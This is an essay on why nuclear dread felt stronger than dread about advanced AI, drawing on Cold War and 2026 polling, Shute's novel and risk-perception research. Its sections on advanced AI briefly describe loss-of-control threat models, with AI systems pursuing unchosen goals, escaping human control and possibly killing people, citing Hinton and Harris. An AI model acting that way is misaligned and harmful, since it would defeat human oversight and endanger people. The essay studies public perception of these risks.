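# Why Nuclear Dread Was Easier to Feel than Dread about Advanced AI

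## The two dangers and what it means to feel dread

Nuclear dread is the fear of atomic war that many people felt in the decades after 1945, some of them for years. Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems, existing or expected, that can do most intellectual work and act with little supervision. Since 2023, scientists and company executives have repeatedly compared the danger of such systems with that of nuclear war. Some of the people who take the AI danger most seriously say they believe in it but cannot feel it, at least not as their parents or grandparents felt the danger of the bomb. Dread here means felt fear of a coming catastrophe, as distinct from the belief that it is possible.

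### The bomb

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later another dropped one on Nagasaki. These are the only nuclear weapons that have been used in war. Estimates of the dead in the two cities by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

For four years only the United States had the bomb, so Americans who feared it mostly feared a future danger. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, brought that danger closer. Then, in November 1952, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. Its force was about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union had a comparable design by 1955. While an atomic bomb could destroy the middle of a city, a hydrogen bomb could destroy all of it and scatter radioactive dust, called fallout, over people hundreds of kilometres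 away who had not been targeted. With a few hundred such weapons on each side, and by the end of the 1950s long-range missiles to carry them, a war threatened entire societies.

People feared the end of humanity before they had weapons that could cause it. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, an essay published in The Nation in September 2026, revisits the magazine's coverage from 1945. Days after Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, argued that the end of humanity was only a matter of time unless an international body controlled the bomb. By October, two months after Hiroshima and when no enemy yet had the bomb, an editorial in the magazine had concluded that fear of a possible foe weighed more in politics than the more distant fear of atomic destruction.

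### Advanced AI

Warnings about AI describe two dangers. One is misuse, in which people use AI systems to attack other people, for instance by breaking into computers or designing a virus. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose, and people can no longer stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, distinguishes between the two. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he called misuse more urgent but described his own mission as warning about machines that become smarter than people and no longer need them.

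Loss of control is the harder idea to grasp, and films have not made it easier. In his much-watched TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris set aside the picture of malicious robot armies. He argued that companies and governments will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is so valuable, until the machines are far more competent than their makers and begin to improve themselves. From then on, he argued, a slight divergence between their goals and human goals could be enough to destroy people, even if the machines felt no hatred. He compared this with how people treat ants, which nobody hates but builders kill by the thousand to put up a building.

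Fortune reported that Hinton put the chance of AI systems taking over at 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess". He thought nearly all experts could agree that the probability was above 1 percent and below 99 percent.

### The sentence of 2023

Much of the present comparison between AI and the bomb goes back to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were themselves building the most capable systems. Harris had already drawn the analogy by asking for something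 like a Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, to work out how to make AI safe, but the statement's list of signatories was new.

The sentence makes a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. The signatories asked for the risk of extinction to be treated as a public priority among others. They didn't estimate its probability, explain how extinction would happen, or say how anyone feels about it. The press release's headline, which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", went further than the text they had signed.

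Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, drew the historical parallel himself when he said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb. The work was secret in those years, so the public did not know there was anything to dread, and the few who were afraid were physicists who reasoned from calculations. If that is the right period for the comparison, then anyone who compares the public mood about AI in 2023 with that about the bomb in, say, 1962 is looking at AI just before the danger arrives and at the bomb long after it did.

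### Five things that pass for fear

A person who says "I am afraid of AI" may mean any of several things, and people who argue about whether the fear is strong enough tend to switch between these meanings.

The simplest response to a danger is belief, which means judging that the catastrophe could happen and perhaps estimating its probability, as Hinton does. Stated concern is how worried people say they are when a survey asks about a named danger. Answering takes little effort, and the interviewer has already raised the subject. Salience is how readily the danger comes to mind when nobody has mentioned it, such as while washing dishes or deciding how to vote. Dread is the feeling itself, strong enough to spoil an evening. Action covers anything from signing a letter to changing careers.

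People can easily believe in a danger without voicing concern about it or having it in mind. The organisers of the 2023 statement seem to have thought that more people believed in the risk than said so. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to overcome that obstacle. Hendrycks's remark that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 is about attention rather than belief, since most people in 2019 would presumably have agreed, if asked, that pandemics happen.

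The novel *On the Beach* (Shute, 1957) distinguishes all five better than most surveys can. A thirty-seven-day nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the fallout is drifting south towards Melbourne, where the characters expect it around September. They all know it is coming, and they hear on the wireless which towns have gone. One Sunday morning Peter Holmes, a naval officer, and his wife Mary plan their garden for the next ten years. They mean to take out two trees and to have vegetables next summer, and Mary would like a flowering gum, which takes about five years to bloom. Moira Davidson, who is staying for the weekend, quietly asks whether she is crazy or they are. A little later she answers herself: "None of us really believe it's ever going to happen—not to us."

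"Believe" is probably the wrong word, because Moira has just said, correctly and without hesitation, that none of them will be there in six months' time. The feeling is missing for most of the book. Shute wrote that the devastation of the north "was not real" to Dwight Towers, the American submarine captain, who had seen nothing of it. Towers still means to buy a sailing boat when he goes home on leave to his wife and children in Connecticut. Lack of salience is a separate problem. Moira's mother hopes to see her daughter married, with children, and when her husband points out that there is not much time for that, she says that she keeps forgetting. Dread does come in fits, mostly to Moira. When Towers tells her which month it will happen, she gets restlessly to her feet and wants to go dancing.

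Action is the most curious of the five. Moira's father, a careful farmer, still harrows his pastures for next year's grass. But he is thinking of shearing the sheep in August this time, since by October it might not get done. The same knowledge has changed his plans for the shearing but not for the pastures, and no visible feeling played a part in either.

The story is one writer's invention, and his characters' calm is more sensible than it looks because they can no longer do anything about the danger. People who read about AI risk still can. But the danger that the Holmeses fail to feel is nuclear, so a gap between belief and feeling is not peculiar to AI. Shute's readers did feel what his characters could not. According to The Conversation, the book sold over 100,000 copies within six weeks, and reviewers praised its "emotional wallop".

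Harris gave a real example of this gap in his talk about AI. He told his audience that they would not find a coming famine fun but do find death by science fiction fun, and that this worried him more than almost anything else about AI. Then he included himself: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk." Retellings tend to omit this admission. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, attributed the missing response to "most people". The remark is more interesting in the first person, because nobody can explain it by saying that Harris had not understood the argument.

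### Where the difference might come from

The claim to test is that people who believe in the danger from advanced AI find it harder to feel dread than earlier generations did about the bomb. Both halves of the claim are doubtful. Nuclear fear was less constant than people remember. Protest came in waves, and there were long stretches of what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing, the shutting off of feeling in the face of mass death. Stated concern about AI, meanwhile, was very high in the polls of September 2026. If the claim is at least partly true, the most likely explanation is that the nuclear danger gave people more to react to emotionally, in five ways.

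The nuclear danger came with pictures of a flattened city and a mushroom cloud. People who warn about losing control of AI have to rely on comparisons. Hinton's favourite is a tiger cub, which is cute now but could kill its owner later, and he has offered it as the best way to "understand it emotionally". In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called it "very spooky" when a friend's drone, which had cost less than 200 pounds, followed him through the woods from about two metres behind. When the interviewer asked how he felt about his life's work, after a discussion of whether AI might wipe people out, he answered that it was a bit sad that AI would not be only a good thing. His tone in one interview is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if people react more strongly to dangers they can see.

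People could also learn the names of those the bomb had killed and hear from survivors. The victims of a loss of control over AI are so far hypothetical.

Each side in the nuclear standoff also had an enemy, whereas with AI there are too many candidates. Hinton alone has named bad actors, the machines themselves, companies that put profit before safety and, as Fortune (2026) recalled, "the capitalist system" in which rich people will use AI to replace workers. The essay in The Nation adds that in a nuclear war someone had to give the order, and that on a few occasions someone refused. Loss of control over AI, as Harris describes it, need not involve anyone who gives an order or could refuse one.

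A child could understand how nuclear disaster would happen: a leader gives the order, the missiles fly, and the cities burn. When asked how a superintelligent machine might get rid of people, Hinton mentioned a slow and very contagious virus, then said there were so many ways that it was not worth speculating about them. That reasoning may be sound, but it leaves a listener with little to imagine.

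AI is also useful in everyday work, as the hydrogen bomb never was, so anyone who dreads it has to dread something that already helps people. Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint to a health service, and a chatbot has cut the time she needs for each from 25 minutes to five. Hinton himself expects wonderful things from AI in medicine and education.

### Whether weak feeling is a mistake

The weaker feeling may reflect weaker evidence, so it isn't necessarily an error. By 1946 nobody needed an argument to show that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. When Harris gave his talk in June 2016, ChatGPT was more than six years away, and his case rested on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. A listener who was 80 percent sure of each assumption,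 and treated them as independent, would have put the odds of all three being true at about even. That would still leave open whether such machines would harm anyone. Mild unease seems a fair response. Some critics of the 2023 statement, TechTarget reported, wanted society to deal with bias in existing AI systems instead, and they would not see a lack of dread about extinction as a failure.

In a May 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to trust a calm gut less. He started from the rule that a person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks it 80 percent likely that the next model will be impressive. If an impressive model would move them to 22.5 percent and a disappointing one to 10, the average is still 20. They can consistently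 predict that they will probably become slightly more worried. But if they know that an impressive model would frighten them into an estimate of 40 percent, the average is 34, which should already be their estimate. Carlsmith argued that things seem more real when people encounter them directly, so even those who foresaw a development may be shaken when it arrives. He had come to give less weight to his own gut feeling, which was that doom was less likely than his arguments implied.

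This applies only to people who are already convinced by the arguments, and it isn't obvious that even they should want to feel the dread. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, is a first-hand account by someone who came to feel, at about the same time, both the likelihood of an early death and the danger from AI. It warns about the costs of this but acknowledges some benefits.

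## How many people were afraid of nuclear war, and how many fear AI

From 1944 into the 1970s, polling organisations asked Americans about 200 times whether they expected the United States to fight another world war within a certain number of years. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects the answers and tries to explain why they rose and fell. The question was about expectation rather than fear. It did not mention nuclear weapons, but most people probably thought of them. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that since 1946 between 63 and 79 percent of Americans had believed that any later major war would be nuclear.

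### Expecting a war

The polling company Gallup often set the limit at five years. These are some of the results that Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reprinted:

| Date of poll | Expected a world war within five years | Did not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | 16% |
| October 1953 | 56% | 27% |
| November 1957 | 34% | 43% |
| August 1959 | 19% | 56% |
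| July 1960 | 47% | 39% |
| March 1961 | 32% | 50% |
| September 1961 | 53% | 34% |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% |
| June 1965 | 34% | 53% |

The share of Americans expecting a world war peaked in March 1951, a few months after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and again in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. In August 1959 fewer than one in five expected a world war within five years. That share had fallen by three quarters since March 1951, even though both sides had acquired hydrogen bombs in the meantime and a war would have been far more destructive. People seem to have been judging how likely the governments were to fight, regardless of how destructive their weapons were.

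Mueller's analysis supports that reading. He compared 160 polls from 1947 to 1963 with daily scores of how hostile or conciliatory each side had been, which two other researchers had worked out from the front page of the New York Times. The number of years a question covered explained 70 percent of the variation in the answers, since more people will expect a war within 25 years than within one. Adding the newspaper scores and the effect of the Korean War raised that to 90 percent. Hostile acts in the previous two months had a considerable effect on whether people expected war, but acts more than four months old had little.

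The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago was conducting a survey in late November 1950 when China entered the Korean War. Of the people interviewed between 24 and 27 November, 37 percent expected a world war within two years. Of those interviewed over the next five days, 58 percent did. Mueller noted that peaks like this one soon passed.

Mueller concluded that such polls cannot establish precisely how many people believed war was imminent, but can show whether the number was rising or falling, as long as the wording stays the same. In the mid-1940s, when the Roper poll let people answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it", fewer expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten in polls that didn't offer that answer. In 1976 interviewers asked half of a sample about a "war" in the next ten years and the other half about a "world war";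 57 percent expected a war and 43 percent a world war. The same caution applies to polls about AI.

### The week of the missiles

If Americans ever felt nuclear dread all at once, it was probably during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. On October 22, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had installed nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the United States would blockade the island until they were removed. The two governments reached an agreement on October 28. Pollsters had almost stopped asking about world war by 1962, and Mueller found virtually no poll responses from the crisis.

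Smith quotes someone whose parents moved the child's bed into their room after Kennedy's speech that week, because it might be their last night alive together. A University of Michigan student told researchers about feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless" that week.

Smith compared these accounts with an improvised NORC survey. NORC had interviewed people in four small Illinois communities in March 1962 for another purpose. When the crisis came, its interviewers returned to two of the communities and reinterviewed 547 people between 27 October and 4 November. About 65 percent had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" during the previous week, compared with just over a quarter in the spring.

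But only 11.5 percent of people had changed any plans because of Cuba, and 4 percent had done something for their own safety or survival. When interviewers asked what had bothered people most that week, 41 percent mentioned Cuba, but only 2 percent of all the worries they listed were about surviving a war. Twenty-nine percent had thought about death, down from 37 percent in the spring.

The questions about mood come closer to measuring dread. NORC had asked in the spring how often people felt various pleasant and unpleasant things, and it asked again during the crisis. Pleasant feelings had become less common, but the average score for unpleasant ones rose only from 5.7 to 5.8. The share who called themselves very happy rose from 23 to 28 percent. Physical signs of stress changed little, but the share of people drinking more alcohol than usual was 17 percentage points higher than the share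 drinking less.

Smith concluded that the public did not panic, and for these two communities that seems right. The survey cannot settle much beyond that.

The settlement came on the second day of interviewing, so most of these people probably knew the week had ended well when they described it. Nobody interviewed them on the night of the 24th, when the outcome was still unknown. They also lived in small communities, and the fear may have been worse in New York or Washington. Smith thought fear of war probably peaked nationally in that last week of October, although no national figures exist to confirm it. But people are less likely to misremember what they did than what they felt, and hardly any of them had stocked a cellar or left town.

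### How often people worried

The surveys of the 1980s show the same gap over a longer period. According to Fiske, the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear war within the respondent's lifetime was about one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. The share of people who rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor had risen from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent. Fiske combined the two beliefs and calculated that people were giving themselves roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

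Fiske found that most Americans reported fear, terror or sadness if an interviewer raised the subject of nuclear war, but otherwise seldom thought about it and took no political action. She compared them to a friend with cancer who faced the same odds. The friend reported fear when asked, but she did not worry often and went on with her normal life. Fiske did not give a percentage for worry, so her "seldom" is only a rough summary of other people's studies.

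Teenagers are the main exception. The *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1996* (1996) reports a yearly survey that asked about 2,500 to 3,300 American high-school seniors how often they worried about various national problems. In the class of 1984, 69.4 percent worried "often" or "sometimes" about the chance of nuclear war, while about a quarter worried that much about population growth. The figure for nuclear war was still 69.1 percent in 1986. It then fell almost every year, to 45.1 percent in 1990 and 20 percent in 1995. Students who worried only occasionally could answer "sometimes", but asking how often people worry comes closer to measuring dread than asking whether they are concerned.

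This may help explain why nuclear fear now looks so universal. The class of 1984 is about sixty, and its members are the parents of many of the people who compare their feelings about AI with an earlier generation's. Fiske also warned her colleagues about false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's attitudes. Researchers and activists who thought about nuclear war every day, and who wrote many of the books about it, were liable to overestimate how much it disturbed everyone else.

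Even after the Cold War, people could believe in a nuclear danger without worrying about it much. Pew Research Center's *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism* came after Senator Richard Lugar's failed presidential campaign, which had centered on the subject. In the survey, 72 percent of Americans thought terrorists might attack a US city with a weapon of mass destruction, but only 13 percent worried about it a great deal, and 59 percent said they were not worried.

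### The problem that few people named

Pollsters have a standard question for finding out what is already on people's minds, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents get no list to choose from and have to think of a danger themselves, so their answers measure salience.

A crisis could push war to the top of people's concerns. Foreign affairs rose from 35 percent of the answers in June 1962 to 72 percent in November. Smith's figures for November show 31 percent for Cuba, 21 percent for the threat of war in general and 3 percent for war with Russia. By September 1963 Cuba had fallen to 3 percent.

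In calmer times, few people named nuclear war when surveys asked the standard question about the most important problem facing the country today. They may have seldom thought about it, or the wording may have led them to name other problems, since nuclear war is a future threat to the whole world. In the last years of the Cold War, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) studied these two explanations in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*. A generation later, Jon Krosnick and other colleagues returned to the same question because hardly anyone was naming global warming.

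In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, gave a national panel of 906 adults one of four versions of the question, chosen at random. The table gives the share who named each problem first:

| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Peace and war in general | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
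| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 8% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Most serious problem the world will face later on if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% | 5% | 2% |

Changing the wording moved the environment from almost nowhere to first place, but it barely changed how many people named nuclear weapons. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November had much the same result. Between the first version of the question and the last, the share naming the environment rose from 2 to 21 percent, and the share naming nuclear weapons rose from 0 to 3 percent. So the usual question misses some concern about distant, worldwide dangers, but in 2009 little of that missed concern was about nuclear weapons. That was twenty years after the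 Cold War, and a question about the world's future might have found far more concern about them in 1984.

Giving people a list also changes the answers. In January 1963 NORC handed a national sample a card with eight issues on it, and 24 percent chose the danger of a world war as the most important, behind communism in the United States at 31 percent. Fallout shelters were also on the card, and 41 percent chose them as the least important. Yet in 1960, 72 percent had told Gallup they favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters, a result that, read alone, would suggest the country was preoccupied with shelters.

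### What people say about AI

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, 73 percent said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. More respondents worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting by themselves.

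CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people can mean much less than human extinction, so this majority and the one Quinnipiac University found did not express the same fear. CBS News also found optimism about what AI might do for science, but more pessimism than optimism overall.

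Many people were worried about AI before 2026. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May 2023 poll in which 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilisation. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent.

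Fear of AI may well have risen steeply between the two polls, but the change from 46 to 73 percent cannot establish that. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac University asked whether it could potentially threaten survival, which is much easier to agree with. By Mueller's rule, only a repeated question can show a trend.

The September figures may also reflect a peak in concern. Quinnipiac University's poll followed what the university described as recent warnings about rogue AI agents. If concern about AI behaves as the expectation of war did in the 1950s, it will fall within months unless the news sustains it. But the majority in the 2023 Reuters report suggests that the drop may be small.

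Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. The 25 percent in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

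That leaves only about two points of overlap. So roughly two thirds of the people who chose AI as a top issue do not think it likely to cause extinction, and they must have chosen it for another reason, perhaps jobs. Voters who did not choose AI may still be troubled about it. If they have only two choices, they may choose prices and health care because the next government can affect those.

### Setting the two dangers side by side

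The most similar survey questions about nuclear war and AI come from the last few years. In November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, a survey asked 2,538 American adults about the possibility of nuclear war in the next five years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 69 percent were extremely or somewhat concerned, the highest figure since the survey began in 2018, and 33 percent were extremely concerned. Quinnipiac University's 2026 figures for AI were 73 and 38 percent.

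The two results are too close to show that Americans are less willing to say they fear AI. They are not exactly comparable, because the nuclear question covered a limited period and the AI question did not, and "extremely" is a stronger word than "very". Each survey also took place when the danger it asked about seemed worse than usual.

When pollsters have asked the same people about several dangers, AI has caused less concern than some of the others. YouGov's polling on possible causes of human extinction, which included nuclear weapons and world war, found at least four that concerned more Americans than AI did. That polling predates the events of 2026, and the order may have changed. Concern about nuclear weapons has persisted. In an online YouGov survey in October 2025, 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about Russia having nuclear weapons, and 49 percent were concerned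 about their own country having them.

Public views on nuclear and AI policy also look similar. Fiske reported that 77 percent of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms in the early 1980s. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Supporting a policy in a poll requires no further action, and supporters of the nuclear freeze took very little.

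The clearest difference is in salience, and it supports the claim that the bomb weighed more on people. In January 1963, 24 percent chose world war as the country's most important issue when they could choose only one, while in 2026, 6 percent chose AI when they could choose two. Some of that difference must come from the short list on NORC's card, and some from the timing, three months after the missile crisis. But even in the spring of 1962, before the crisis, more than a quarter of the people in those Illinois communities had thought about the bomb or fallout within the past week.

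There is no common scale for comparing dread of nuclear war with dread of AI. The nuclear evidence consists of mood scores from two small communities and teenagers' reports of how often they worried, while the AI polls described here cover concern, likelihood and political priorities. The 38 percent who are very concerned about human survival may include people who lie awake over it and people who had not thought about it until the interviewer asked. Asking today's high-school seniors how often they worry about AI, as earlier seniors were asked about nuclear war, would be an inexpensive way to begin to distinguish these groups.

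## Which hazards people dread, and how usefulness softens the judgement

The polls about nuclear war and AI asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare. In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon faced a similar problem in comparing hazards as different as bicycles and nuclear reactors. They wanted to know why people accept some risks but demand protection from others that kill far fewer. They developed the psychometric method, now a standard way to study how lay people judge hazards. It gives each hazard a score for "dread risk", which is related to felt fear but not the same.

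### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands a list of thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in almost the same wording with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013.

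Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item, and others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally, they rated all thirty items on nine seven-point scales describing the kind of risk each posed.

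The researchers average the participants' ratings into a table of thirty hazards by nine scales, then correlate all 36 pairs of scales. In 2013, risks that participants thought exposed people knew little about also tended to be ones they thought scientists knew little about (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The risks they dreaded tended to be ones they thought would be fatal (0.75).

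When so many scales rise and fall together, a few underlying dimensions, or factors, may account for most of the pattern. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding them. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its loading, and the sum of its squared loadings is the share of its variation that the factors explain. In 2013, the dread scale had loadings of −0.20 and 0.90, so the two factors explained 0.04 + 0.81, or 85 percent, of its variation. Across all nine scales they explained 84 percent, compared with 80 percent in 1978.

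The table shows the 2013 loadings, along with the average ratings of nuclear power and motor vehicles:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to not known by those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
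| Known to not known by science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 5.70 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Hazards score high on dread risk if people see them as catastrophic, uncontrollable, likely to be fatal and dreaded. They score high on unknown risk if people see them as new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. The two factors were less distinct in the 1978 study, where the question about dread loaded almost equally on both (0.67 and 0.60). The names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" come from later studies by the same group.

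### Where the nuclear hazards fell

In the early studies, people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. The original thirty items did not include nuclear weapons, but a larger study of 81 hazards did. Paul Slovic, one of the Oregon psychologists, described its results in *Science* in 1987. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread risk. Nuclear war was nearer the middle on unknown risk, presumably because people thought they knew roughly what it would do and how quickly.

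Slovic also found that dread risk was the more important dimension for policy. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strict regulation imposed. The broad support for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s fits that finding.

The replication weakens the evidence for this link. In 1978, participants wanted the biggest safety improvements in the things they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average considered that level of risk about acceptable. They also wanted skiing to become seven to twelve times safer, which suggests some of the numbers are noise.

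Nuclear power's rating had changed too, falling from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth among the thirty items, but it still had the highest average on the question about dread. The two samples were small and drawn from different populations, so the comparison is rough. If the shift is real, Americans had become used to nuclear power and still dreaded it. Familiarity with AI might therefore not be enough to stop people dreading it.

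### Where AI would fall

Neither list of thirty items included AI, and there seems to be no study in which the same people rated AI and nuclear weapons for both dread and unfamiliarity. Comparisons of the two on Slovic's dimensions are therefore guesses.

It is fairly easy to guess where loss of control would fall on these scales. Nobody could opt out of the risk or avoid it through personal skill. The danger is new, mostly in the future and poorly understood even by specialists, and at its worst it would kill very many people. That would put it at the bad end of eight of the nine scales, much like nuclear power in the 1970s. A high score on both dimensions ought to mean strong dread.

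But a high score on unknown risk may not add to the fear. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors to predict how risky people thought each item was, dread risk raised the estimate and unknown risk lowered it by about as much (coefficients of 4.36 and −4.48). People rated handguns and nuclear power the riskiest, followed by smoking and firefighting, and most of the dangers of these are well known. If AI followed the same pattern, being poorly understood would make it seem less dangerous. It may well not, because the least understood risks on the list included food colouring, which tells us little about a technology that might end civilisation.

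The dread scale is the only one that cannot be filled in by reasoning about AI. It asked whether people had learned to live with each risk and could think about it fairly calmly, or had great dread of it, "on the level of a gut reaction". The question is about people in general, so someone who has never worried about a reactor can still answer, correctly, that people dread reactors.

In 2013, surgery had the second highest average on this scale, after nuclear power and ahead of flying and handguns. Presumably few participants were dreading an operation as they answered. They knew what surgery was, and would probably have felt the dread if a surgeon had called to schedule it.

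Nuclear weapons are an even better example of a hazard that people rate as dreadful without worrying about it much. Slovic's article put them at the far end of dread risk in the same decade that Fiske found most Americans seldom thought about nuclear war. If a study gave AI the same score, it would show that people put the two dangers in the same category, but they might still worry little about either.

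### How a benefit changes a risk

People tend to judge the technologies they consider riskier to be less beneficial. Across actual technologies, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, since people have little reason to tolerate something both dangerous and useless. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that the inverse link in people's judgements depended on whether they had a good or bad feeling about the technology as a whole. People who liked a technology thought its benefits were high and its risks low, and people who disliked it thought the reverse. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging both risk and benefit from a single overall feeling.

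A correlation alone cannot show that feeling is responsible, so Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson ran two experiments, published in 2000. In one, they made some participants judge quickly. Hurrying them strengthened the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, as one would expect if they were falling back on a feeling. If they had been weighing evidence, time pressure should only have made their answers less consistent.

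In the other experiment, participants read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. The text described either the risk or the benefit as high or low, and gave no information about the other quality. Participants often changed their judgement of that other quality anyway. For example, those who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to judge it less risky.

Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment with much larger samples in 2021 and again found a strong inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. But they did not replicate the finding that telling people a technology has few benefits makes them think it riskier. The bomb's lack of everyday usefulness may therefore not have added to people's fear of it. The study did replicate the finding that telling people a technology has high benefits makes them think it less risky, so AI's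 usefulness could still reduce fear of AI.

If the same effect occurs outside the laboratory, someone who gets good help from a chatbot every morning may come to think of AI as safer without learning anything about its dangers. But the experiments measured judgements people made soon after reading a short text, and years of daily use may not have the same effect.

Neither of the two studies of thirty hazards found a significant relationship between perceived risk and benefit. In 2013, nuclear power scored 64 for risk and 58 for benefit. But different people judged risk and benefit, and the researchers told each group to ignore the other quality. This should weaken any link that comes from one person's overall feeling. Because people often share likes and dislikes, some link should remain, so the result still counts a little against the idea that feeling determines everything.

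### Seventy-one statements about AI

The best evidence on how people judge AI's risks and benefits together comes from Germany. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 adults whose age, gender and education roughly matched the population's. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as making medical diagnoses or determining warfare. Each participant rated a random fifteen of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. Across the 71 statements, average risk and average usefulness had a correlation of −0.52, meaning that people tended to see the riskier developments as less useful.

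The same group then put the statements to 119 academic AI experts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared each person's average ratings, which could range from −100 to +100:

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Average overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
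| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the public's view of whether AI was a good thing overall, and about three times as much in the experts'. These weights come from a regression, which estimates how much each judgement contributes to overall value while holding the other constant. Together, the two judgements explained 82 percent of the variation in overall value for the public but only 55 percent for the experts.

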